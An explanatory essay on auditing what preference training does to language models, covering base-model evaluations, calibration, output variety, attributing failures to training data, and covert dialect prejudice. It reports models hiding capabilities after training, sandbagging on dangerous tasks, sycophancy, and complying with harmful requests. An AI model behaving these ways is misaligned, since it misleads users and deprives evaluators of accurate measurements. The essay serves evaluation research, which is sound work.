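The LessWrong discussion *run evals on base models too* is about whether tests of dangerous abilities should include the base model. The opening post criticized DeepMind for running its capability tests only on models that had been through RLHF or its AI-feedback equivalent. Such training can stop a model from displaying an ability without removing it. In the post's example, trainers reward a chess program for putting up a good fight and punish it for winning. Its rating would fall, but it would still need much of its skill to lose convincingly to players of every level.

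A reply disputed that this describes current training, arguing that developers want models to be good at software engineering and long tasks, so they have no reason to suppress those abilities through preference training. The reply accepted the concern for areas such as bioweapons and cybercrime, where a trained model may refuse or make little effort. But it held that base models are a poor remedy because they do badly on long, open-ended tasks even with extensive prompting. It cited tests by METR, which evaluates AI systems, in which the GPT-4 base model performed poorly, probably with about ten worked examples in its prompt.

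The reply recommended testing a "helpful-only" model, trained to do every task as well as it can without safety restrictions. The original poster agreed that such a model would score higher than the base model, but worried about creating one at all. Another participant suggested lightly fine-tuning the base model for the task being tested. Another comment defended using base models when the ability comes from pretraining and the prompt resembles the original text, such as a chess position written in the notation of published game records.

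The reply is more convincing for dangerous abilities, because a base model's weak result on a long task is poor evidence of what it could do after a little training. But an audit of preference data has to establish what the model did before training, and no helpful-only model can show that, because its training changes behaviour too. The auditor therefore still needs the base model for short answers, and for long tasks also needs a comparison model, lightly fine-tuned on a few hundred neutral examples that neither show the failure nor correct it. Repeating the fine-tuning with a separate set of examples shows whether the fine-tuning itself is changing the failure rate.

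### A protocol for the comparison

These results suggest a protocol for each failure:

1. **Fix the elicitations in advance.** Use plain text, the trained model's chat format and two different sets of worked examples, and run every checkpoint on all of them. If the failure appears over several turns, the examples need several turns as well.
2. **Match the sampling.** Draw the same number of answers from each model with the same length limit and the same temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Then repeat the test with each model's recommended settings, because a shared temperature can favour one of them.
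3. **Count unreadable answers separately.** Give the failure rate among all samples and among readable ones, and decide beforehand where to cut off a base model that answers and then carries on with a new question.
4. **Hide the source from the graders.** Shuffle the answers and remove greetings and formatting that the failure doesn't depend on. Ask the graders to guess which model wrote each answer. If they are usually right, the grading wasn't blind, and a confident tone may have affected their judgement of the facts.
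5. **Report both the average and the highest failure rate.** The average across elicitations describes general behaviour, and the highest rate shows how far the failure can still come out.

Suppose the base model fails in 20%, 35%, 18% and 43% of answers under four elicitations, and the trained model fails in 2%, 3%, 2% and 41% under the same four. The average falls from 29% to 12%, but the highest rate falls only from 43% to 41%. Anyone who reported only the averages would miss a failure that training had mostly concealed.

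The highest of several measured rates tends to be too high, because chance errors help determine which one is highest. If the true failure rate is 10% under each of five elicitations and the auditor draws 100 samples for each, the highest measured rate will average between 13% and 14%. The auditor can avoid this by using half of the questions to pick the elicitation with the highest failure rate and the other half to measure its rate. The same procedure applies to the highest success rate when the test is for an ability.

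### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, which a single answer can't show. Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to an answer or the confidence it states in the text, as a figure or phrase. The two can differ, so an auditor has to test them separately.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the calibration error of the model's answer probabilities rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. OpenAI compared only these two versions and kept its training data private, so the result doesn't show whether the preference labels or an earlier stage caused the change.

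Training can worsen a model's calibration without changing which answers it prefers. Suppose a base model gives one option 70% and the other 30% on many questions, and the likelier option is right 70% of the time. If training squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, the likelier option gets 84% but is still right only 70% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability before rescaling, which restores the original 70%, so in this example the base model's calibration can be fully recovered.

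Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart cite two earlier papers for the finding that calibration deteriorates across the stages of post-training. One of them, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), found that an RLHF model looked overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely repaired its calibration. An auditor can run the same check by fitting a temperature on half of the questions and testing it on the rest, topic by topic. If right and wrong answers have the same high confidence, no temperature can separate them, and by this test the property is lost.

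Stated confidence has a clearer link to the reward. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues attached confidence scores to answers and found that reward models preferred high confidence whether the answer was good or bad. Training against such a reward would teach a model to sound certain. An auditor would need SEAL's before-and-after comparison of reward scores to find out whether the annotators were responsible for this preference.

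More recent measurements treat agreement between repeated answers as a measure of confidence. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras drew 16 answers per question from versions of OLMo 3 7B and checked whether the most common answer was more accurate than a single one. On algebra problems, single answers from two versions were right about 49% of the time. The first version had learned from worked solutions and preference pairs, and answered with its reasoning switched off. The second was the base model trained directly with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Taking the most common answer added 7 points for the first and 15 for the second, whose correct answers varied twice as much.

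On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every model's most common answer across samples was less accurate than a single sampled answer. Samples can therefore agree on a false answer. The experiment measured how useful agreement is, not calibration itself, and it used synthetic preference pairs, so it can't show how human labels affect confidence.

### Variety of output

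Human labels could make a model's probabilities too extreme by favouring familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and measure how typical an answer is by how likely a base model finds it. They add it to the reward as α · log π₀(y | x), where α is the strength of the bias. Put into the exact solution for the trained model, this gives:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + αβ) · e^(β · r_true(x, y))

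Here r_true is the reward for everything except typicality. Among answers with the same r_true, training raises each probability to the power 1 + αβ and rescales them to sum to 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, the power is 2, and four jokes that start at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% become 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. At β = 8, the first joke reaches 79%. This narrowing is called mode collapse because the model's answers concentrate on the most common one, the mode.

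The same arithmetic applies to failures. Suppose annotators can't tell a myth from its correction. Squaring the two answers' probabilities and renormalizing them raises a myth that the base model repeats in 60% of answers to 69%, and lowers one repeated in 30% to 16%. Typicality bias can therefore strengthen a widespread misconception and hide a less common one without anyone checking a fact.

To look for the bias in human labels, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer in which both answers had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher likelihood tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An answer's chance of winning was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in likelihood was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. In four other datasets, the preferred answer was the more likely one 51.6% to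 61.7% of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. The paper describes this as 4 to 12 points above chance, which overstates the lowest results. GPT-4 supplied the labels for one of those datasets, and another mixed several kinds of label.

This is decent evidence that annotators prefer typical text, although some of the effect may come from clearer writing, which a correctness rating doesn't capture. The size of the resulting collapse is much less certain. The estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65 for two base models, come from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With α = 0.57 and β = 5, the formula gives a power of 3.85. If the bias works per token, as measured, the power for a 100-token answer is only 1.03. The estimates therefore don't show that typicality bias is a main cause of mode collapse.

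Much of the loss also happens before preference training. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models continue poems, variety in meaning was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Karouzos and colleagues measured two versions of OLMo 3 across 15 tasks. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct answers directly. The changes are percentage points of the base model's variety:

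| Version | Change at SFT | Change at DPO | Change at final reinforcement learning | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think's supervised examples came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the narrow set of teachers explains Think's steep early loss of variety, which left little for DPO to remove. Instruct's supervised training started from the Think model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teachers. Models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety.

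Other results differ on which training stage reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than their target, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. An auditor therefore has to measure variety at every checkpoint instead of assuming that preference training reduced it. Human annotators can't be the direct cause of lost variety in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, because models produced the preference labels. To test the effect of human labels directly, researchers could train one model on the full set of labels and another on a subset in which typical answers win half the time.

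The choice of measure can also mislead. On creative writing, Think's vocabulary became far more varied than the base model's while the meanings of its stories converged, so a count of distinct phrases would have shown an improvement. Some lost variety is welcome because it consists of errors. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the decline in variety remained in one coding test, compared with 83% in an instruction-following test. The auditor should measure the variety of acceptable answers separately.

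Prompting can bring back part of the variety. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each. On the poem test after DPO, this kept 66.8% of the base model's variety, while an ordinary request kept 23.8%. When asked directly for a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet named California 95% of the time. With Verbalized Sampling, its stated probabilities were close to how often the states appear in a public pretraining dataset.

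The probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may add little. In the joke test, an ordinary request scored 30.0 for variety, a plain request for five jokes scored 58.8, and Verbalized Sampling scored 62.5. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that nothing done at the time of use can fully solve the problem. They found that switching off the model's written reasoning didn't restore variety, but they didn't try asking for several answers at once. The Verbalized Sampling results suggest that much of the variety is hidden rather than lost. They don't show that the base model's original spread has survived, because a model listing several answers can make each one differ from those already in the list. An auditor should therefore compare the content of the base and trained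 models' answers as well as their variety. If the base model's less common answers return at roughly their old rates, training had hidden them, but if the list contains only new variations on the favourite, the original spread hasn't come back.

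## Tracing a change to a training stage and to the data

Even a fair comparison between a base model and its final version shows only that a failure became more or less common, not that the preference labels were responsible. The final model has also learned from SFT examples and perhaps from a later round of reinforcement learning. Within preference training, the text of the answers and the training settings can change behaviour too. To find the cause, an auditor has to change one of these things, train again and measure the difference.

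### The comparison arms

Each version of the model in such an experiment is an arm. The base and SFT models usually exist already. The other arms all start from the same SFT model and use the same settings, so they differ only in their preference pairs. These results are invented, with one answer to each of 500 prompts per arm:

| Arm | Sycophantic answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 | 20% |
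| SFT model | 160 | 32% |
| Preference-trained on all pairs | 205 | 41% |
| Preference-trained without the suspect pairs | 165 | 33% |
| Preference-trained with the suspect pairs' labels reversed | 130 | 26% |
| Preference-trained without an equal number of random pairs | 200 | 40% |

The auditor might find the suspect pairs by searching for features that the labels reward, or by using the attribution methods described below. The auditor should finalize the list of pairs before retraining and test the models on prompts that were not used to choose the pairs.

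The arm with random removals is necessary because a smaller dataset usually means fewer training steps, which could lower the rate regardless of which pairs were removed. Chehbouni and colleagues did not include this arm when they filtered identity terms out of HH-RLHF. An arm with reversed labels also needs a comparison arm with randomly flipped labels, because even random flips weaken everything the model learns from the labels.

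Retraining a large model several times is expensive. If training used a separate reward model, the auditor can first retrain only that model on each version of the data, compare the results using best-of-N sampling, and then run full training only for the versions that look most informative.

### Assigning the change to stages and pairs

In the example, sycophancy rose by 21 points between the base model and the preference-trained one. SFT accounts for 12 of those points and preference training for nine. Leaving out the suspect pairs lowers the final rate by eight points, with this 95% interval:

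0.08 ± 1.96 · √( 0.41 · 0.59 / 500 + 0.33 · 0.67 / 500 ) = 0.08 ± 0.06

The effect could therefore be from about 2 to 14 points. The difference from the random-removal arm is seven points, with an interval of about 1 to 13. The suspect pairs probably contributed, but an auditor shouldn't report that they caused eight ninths of the rise during preference training.

The formula treats the answers in the two arms as independent. If both arms answered the same 500 prompts, the auditor can get a narrower interval by counting the prompts on which only one arm's answer was sycophantic. If that was the model trained on all pairs for 60 prompts and the other model for 20, the interval is about 5 to 11 points.

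Neither interval includes the randomness of training. Two runs on identical data can produce different models, for instance because the pairs come in a different order. If the sycophancy rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, the original interval widens to about 0 to 16. An auditor with one run per arm may gain more from a second run than from another 500 prompts.

The effect of a training stage also depends on the stages before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore compares five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm), and SFT followed by both, in each order. In the invented example, preference training multiplied the odds of sycophancy by about 1.5. If it had multiplied the base model's odds by the same amount, the rate would have risen from 20% to 27%, or seven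 points instead of nine.

The effects of removing different groups of preference pairs don't necessarily add up. Suppose a dataset contains two groups of pairs that favor flattery, and either is enough to teach the model to flatter. Leaving out one group at a time would change almost nothing, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that both are harmless. A lack of effect is therefore weak evidence that a group is harmless, unless the auditor has also tried removing it together with similar groups.

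### What training on HH changed in four models

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) measured several failures at each stage. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B, on about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They first used SFT to train each model on the chosen answers, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the resulting model. For PPO, they used a public reward model trained on the same pairs, which ranked 69% of held-out pairs correctly.

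| Test | Change from base model to PPO or DPO | Where most of the change occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: worst of five continuations for each of about 1,200 provocative passages | No clear net change | Slight rise at SFT, then a fall |
| Stereotypes: share of 1,152 statements the model agreed with | From under 0.4 to over 0.8 | SFT |
| Wrongdoing: share of 983 wrong acts the model failed to call wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | Fell at SFT and again afterwards |
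| Truthfulness: accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | Fell by 25% on average | SFT |
| Privacy: leaks of personal details the user had asked it to protect | Rose by 12% on average | PPO and DPO |

The last two figures are presumably relative to the starting values, like the paper's 31% improvement on wrongdoing. The researchers expect similar trends in larger models but tested none above seven billion parameters.

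To explain the toxicity result, Li and colleagues scored the training answers with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. The chosen answers averaged 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 5.7% of them scored above 0.5. The rejected answers averaged 0.18, with 8.6% above 0.5. They propose that SFT copied the toxic chosen answers, while PPO and DPO learned from the differences between chosen and rejected answers, where the chosen one was usually less toxic. This fits the findings of Geng and colleagues.

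The evidence for this is weak. The changes in toxicity were mostly within the margin of error, so there may have been little to explain. Training a model to copy the chosen answers, 5.7% of which are toxic, would also reduce its toxicity if it started above that rate, so judging the explanation requires knowing how toxic the base model is on the same HH prompts. The most direct test would be to repeat SFT without the toxic chosen answers.

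The table doesn't show whether SFT or human preferences caused the rise in agreement with stereotypes, because the SFT examples were the answers that annotators had chosen. An auditor could separate the effect of the labels from that of SFT itself by running SFT on the rejected answers instead. If agreement with stereotypes rose just as much, the cause would be something that both sets of answers share, such as their conversational style, and better labels wouldn't have prevented it.

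### When SFT and preference labels come from different data

To separate the effects of the training stage from those of the data, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on one of two SFT datasets and then on preference pairs. At each checkpoint, they asked the model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

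SFT quickly changed the models' stances. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, hardly changed the share of neutral answers but raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. These shifts matched the data, where 72.3% of the sampled WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the sampled Alpaca answers were supportive.

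Preference training on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback changed the stances much less, and Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in both datasets mostly took similar positions. They call the changes minimal, but some of their figures show larger ones. On climate change, supportive answers rose by 20 points after PPO on UltraFeedback and by 27 after SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model.

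They then wrote 9,453 synthetic pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, and trained models with the preference labels in each direction. This applies the reversed-label arm to a whole dataset. DPO strongly increased support for immigration when the supportive answers were labelled as preferred, and moved the model partway towards opposition when the opposing answers were. The labels must have caused that difference, since the text was the same.

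PPO used the same pairs but moved support by at most two points in either direction. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. So when an arm shows no effect, optimisation may have been too weak for the labels to matter. Yang and colleagues add another reason to examine SFT data. In two of their three model families, the SFT examples scored about as high for sycophancy, on average, as the preference data.

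### A new belief or a readier "yes"

The stereotype result could also be explained by the model simply becoming more likely to say "yes". Li and colleagues presented each statement, asked whether the model agreed, and ended the prompt with "Between Yes and No, I choose". They counted each "yes" as agreement with a stereotype. The wrongdoing test used the same ending after asking whether an act was wrong. All 983 acts were wrong, so "yes" was always correct. A greater tendency to say "yes" would therefore make a model look more prejudiced on the first test and more ethical on the second, and the results changed in those directions.

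Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy caused the stereotype result. But the prompt doesn't say that the user believes the statement, so the result doesn't meet Shapira and colleagues' narrow definition of sycophancy. It may be closer to what survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a definition of this bias as the tendency to endorse any assertion in a question, "regardless of its content", and cites an estimate that its size in people is around 10%.

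A good control would put each stereotype and its denial to the model in separate prompts. One prompt might state that people from a certain town are lazy, and another that they work as hard as anyone else. These invented results show how the two explanations would differ:

| Model | "Yes" to stereotypes | "Yes" to their denials |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38% | 40% |
| Trained model that says "yes" more readily | 82% | 84% |
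| Trained model that has come to favour the stereotypes | 82% | 12% |

The wrongdoing test must also include innocent acts, such as returning a lost wallet. If the trained model also condemns more of those, it hasn't become better at recognising wrongdoing. The auditor should change the statement rather than the question, because adding a phrase like "don't you agree" makes the meaning of "yes" ambiguous. The auditor can also replace "yes" and "no" with lettered options in random order.

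Tests of pushback have a related problem. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), how often a model changes its answer depends both on how far the user's claim moves it and on how strongly it favoured its original answer. The paper examines 13 base and post-trained checkpoints and argues that post-training changes the strength of that preference far more. Suppose a model favours the right answer by 2 points of log-odds and a user's objection reduces that lead by 1.5, so the model keeps its answer. If training reduces the initial lead to 1, the same objection makes the model switch, although it is no more responsive to the user than before. An auditor can distinguish a weaker initial preference from a greater response to the user by recording the probability of each answer before and after the objection.

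### How influence functions work

Retraining can test a list of suspect pairs, but an auditor first needs the list. Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, without retraining. The method comes from statistics, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The usual formula is

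influence of z on t = −∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, t is a test example, and L is the loss, which is low when the model fits an example well. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on the training example changes as the weights change. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves, and its inverse converts that gradient into a change in the weights. ∇L(t) shows how that change would affect the loss on the test example.

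Suppose that in a toy model with a single weight, a preference pair has a gradient of 2, the curvature is 4, and a sycophantic test answer has a gradient of 3. The influence is −3 · 2 / 4 = −1.5. Giving the pair more weight in training would lower the loss on the sycophantic answer and so make that answer more likely. If the dataset has 100,000 pairs, removing this one would raise the loss by only about 0.000015. Nobody could detect such a small effect by retraining, so a practical check has to remove thousands of high-scoring pairs at once.

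For a language model, H would have as many rows and columns as the model has weights, so researchers approximate it. Li and colleagues used an approximation called DataInf and adapted it to each stage:

- **SFT:** they used the loss for predicting the tokens of the chosen answer.
- **PPO:** they measured the effect of each pair on the reward model, because the language model never trains on the pairs directly.
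- **DPO:** they used the DPO loss, which depends on both answers.

For the test examples, they compared the model's answers from before and after the training stage. They then reversed the sign of each score, so that a positive score meant the pair had pushed the model in the direction of the observed change. They divided each score by the largest absolute score and averaged the results over the dataset. The average for stereotypes in Llama-7B was 0.115 for SFT, 0.044 for PPO and 0.027 for DPO.

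Li and colleagues consider the match between such averages and the benchmark results a validation of the method. The validation is weak, because the division makes averages from different stages hard to compare. If 100 pairs each have a raw score of 1, the average after the division is 1. If one of them has a raw score of 100 instead, the total influence nearly doubles, but the average falls to 0.02. They note that a low average usually means that a few pairs account for most of the influence.

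Li and colleagues also picked some HH pairs that looked harmful and checked their scores, which mostly fitted expectations. In one pair, a user asks whether blonde people are really stupid, and the chosen answer begins by saying that some stereotypes are well founded. Because the researchers picked these pairs themselves, the check doesn't show whether the method could have found them. They also did not retrain any model without the high-scoring pairs, so the scores offer only hypotheses about the cause.

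### Whether influence scores find the right examples

Influence functions rest on assumptions that language models don't meet. The formula requires the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) as a function of the model's weights. Li and colleagues defend using it because the loss functions are convex, but that is true for the model's outputs, not its weights. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that developers rarely train models all the way to a minimum, and that even exact scores for single examples can miss the combined effect of a group.

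They tested the method by training small GPT-2-type models on text with and without a particular grammatical pattern or fact. Because they had removed the relevant sentences themselves, they knew which sentences should score highest for influence. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but often didn't contain the pattern or fact. The test used pretraining sentences, not preference pairs. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that the method performed poorly in most of the settings tested.

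The results for reward models are more encouraging. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, after flipping 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. Influence scores ranked a flipped pair above an unflipped one about 80% of the time. When they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour sycophancy, the figure was 71%. They needed a separate set of trustworthy pairs to calculate the scores, but 50 were enough.

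They then applied the method to the original labels, looking for a bias towards length. People checked the 100 most suspect pairs and 100 random ones:

| Pairs | Wrong label | Right label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most suspect | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

An expert who relabels the suspect pairs will therefore find errors more than three times as often. Automatically flipping all 100 would correct 47 labels and spoil 38, so a person should read them first. In the experiments with planted biases, flipping suspect labels and retraining improved the reward model's accuracy. But Min and colleagues measured this on the same trusted pairs they used to calculate the scores, so an auditor should set aside a second set of trusted pairs for the final test. They didn't test the effect on a language model's answers.

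### Tracing a behaviour to single pairs and retraining

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports the most complete check so far, on OLMo 2 7B. GPT-4o graded the model's 378,341 preference pairs, so the faulty labels weren't human. After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. On 120 prompts of this type, it gave a harmful answer 7.6% of the time. The SFT model almost never did, so the change came from the preference stage.

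Their method uses activations instead of the gradients that influence functions use. They collected 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour, ran a harmful and a harmless answer to each through the SFT model, and subtracted the average activations of one from those of the other. The mean of these differences is a direction for the behaviour. They also computed the difference between the chosen and rejected answers in every training pair, then ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched that direction. This would cost about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method. In many of the top pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

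Xiao and Aranguri then retrained from the SFT model after changing 30,000 pairs:

| Change to the pairs | Harmful answers, top-ranked pairs | Harmful answers, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 2.9% | 6.7% |
| Reverse their labels | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The reported reductions are 63% and 78%, measured from the original 7.6%. They are 57% and 67% when measured from the random arms, which is the fairer comparison. Reversing the suspect labels also lowered the model's score on GSM8K from 72.5% to 68.2%, but random reversals lowered it to 68.5%, so the drop came from reversing so many labels, whichever pairs they belonged to.

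The smaller interventions were less consistent. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.8%, 8.2% and 6.7%, which suggests that retraining alone can move the rate by a percentage point or more. Reversing the labels on only 12,000 suspect pairs gave 6.3% harmful answers, worse than the 5.2% from reversing 12,000 random ones. Removing 30,000 suspect pairs had a much larger effect than the variation between random removals, which is good evidence that those pairs contributed to the harmful answers, but measuring how much would take repeated runs.

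Removing every pair from the four source models most overrepresented among the suspect pairs cut harmful answers to 2.3%, and to 1.2% with a variant of the ranking. The published comparison doesn't include a run with the pairs from four other source models removed, so some of the drop could have come from the smaller dataset.

*Concept Influence* (2026) combines the two approaches by using an activation direction, such as one for an "evil" persona, to guide gradient-based influence scores. It reports higher accuracy than using the direction alone. The combination could help with behaviours that have no typical wording, but an auditor would still have to confirm the result by retraining.

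A method that works on one behaviour can fail on another. Xiao and Aranguri's method failed in the sycophancy tests of *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, where the cause seemed to be spread across the whole dataset. If leaving out suspect pairs has no effect, the auditor should therefore try changing the labels or source models throughout the dataset before ruling out the preference data as the cause.

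## Testing whether a failure was removed or hidden

Retraining experiments can show which data made a failure rarer, but not whether the failure is gone or just no longer appears in the auditor's tests. A long run of clean answers is the usual evidence that a failure is gone, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What a run of clean answers proves

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its answers under one elicitation. The chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that still fits a clean run at 95% confidence:

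p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model gives n test answers without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is ln 20 (2.996) rounded. After 500 clean answers, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.6%. At a rate of 0.6%, a service that received a million such prompts a day would still produce 6,000 failures a day.

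The rule also gives the sample size an auditor needs. If the base model flattered its users in 1 of 200 answers, the auditor needs 600 clean answers from the trained model to be confident that flattery has become rarer. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher takes 30,000 clean answers.

These figures are for independent samples and a perfect grader. If the 500 answers are ten answers to each of 50 prompts, and the failure depends entirely on the prompt, they count as only 50 samples and the bound rises to 6%. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 answers are equivalent to about 91 samples, and the bound is 3.3%. One answer to each of 500 prompts is therefore much better evidence than ten answers to each of 50. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the 0.6% bound rises to 0.75%.

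The bound also applies only to the kind of prompting that produced the samples. If an auditor draws 100 clean answers under each of five prompt formats, the bound is 3% for each format, or about 4.5% if all five bounds must hold together with 95% confidence. Pooling the answers lowers the bound to 0.6%, but only for an equal mix of those five formats. None of these bounds applies to a sixth format, so no number of clean chat answers can rule out the Moon myth in a travel brochure. This gap matters in practice because researchers have repeatedly shown that safety training can be bypassed.

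### Asking indirectly

One way to look for a hidden failure is to ask a question that doesn't mention it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for racial prejudice this way in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

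The researchers gave language models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. They used 2,019 tweets paired with translations that kept the meaning. In one pair, the first version began "I be so happy when I wake up" and the second "I am so happy when I wake up". They also used a second set of tweets that didn't match in meaning, because people who write in different dialects often write about different things.

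The test measures the probability of an adjective t, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", as the next word after a phrase like "a person who says this tends to be". For the matched texts, the score is

score(t) = average of ln( P(t | dialect version) / P(t | standard version) )

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the dialect version and 0.1% after the standard one, that pair contributes ln 2, or 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the adjective with speakers of African American English. For comparison, the researchers measured overt stereotypes by naming the racial group in the prompt.

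They took the adjectives from a series of studies that had asked Americans about racial stereotypes since 1933. These came with ratings of how favourable each adjective is, from −2 to 2. The table compares GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which had RLHF:

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability of overt stereotypes | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| Favourability of covert stereotypes | −1.15 | −1.03 |
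| Strength of overt stereotypes | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Strength of covert stereotypes | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Both overt measures improved significantly but neither covert measure changed significantly, which counts as a concealed failure under the definitions used here. The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive, such as "brilliant", when the prompt named the group, but all negative when it gave only the dialect.

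Hofmann and colleagues also write that human feedback exacerbates the discrepancy between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap in favourability widened from about 1.4 to 2.1 points, but only because the overt stereotypes improved much more than the covert ones. They also remark that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison doesn't support that claim, since the rise from 0.15 to 0.19 could easily be chance. The test also doesn't show that feedback has no effect on covert stereotypes. It used only nine prompts per model, so the change in favourability could be anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.6.

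The prejudice affected the models' decisions as well as the adjectives they chose. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures combine models trained with and without human feedback. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text showed that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the stereotypes.

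An auditor can build similar tests for other failures by writing two versions of a prompt that differ only in a cue that should trigger the failure. To look for hidden sycophancy, the auditor might ask a model to mark the same essay twice, once with a note that the user wrote it and once with a note that a stranger did. Such differences can be small. An auditor who counted verdicts would need roughly 800 texts in each version for an 80% chance of detecting the 6.6-point gap in convictions.

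### Why the labels can miss the covert form

Hofmann and colleagues point out that common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Adding prompts in African American English wouldn't be enough, because covert prejudice is a difference between a model's answers to prompts in different dialects, and annotators only compare answers to the same prompt.

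Suppose a model suggests low-paid work to 60% of people who write in one dialect and 50% of equally qualified people who write in the other. An annotator choosing between "cook" and "accountant" for one request for career advice can't detect this prejudice, because either suggestion may be reasonable for that person. It appears only when someone compares many answers across the two dialects. But annotators can recognize and reject an openly racist answer from a single pair.

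A developer could address this by presenting each request in both dialects and requiring the same preferred answer. Annotators who share the prejudice might still label the two versions differently, so the developer would need to copy the label from one version to the other or check that the two labels match.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested the effect of preference training more directly by doing the training themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF with three methods: DPO, ORPO (a related method that needs no reference model) and RLOO (a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model). They also applied DPO to Mistral 7B, trained Llama for three epochs instead of one, and tried two other preference datasets.

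Llama 3 initially associated both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with African American English and neutral traits with standard English, an unusual pattern that none of the training methods changed much. When the African American English and standard English texts didn't match in meaning, almost every model in the study strongly associated less prestigious jobs with African American English. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that RLHF changes covert bias only marginally and sometimes amplifies it.

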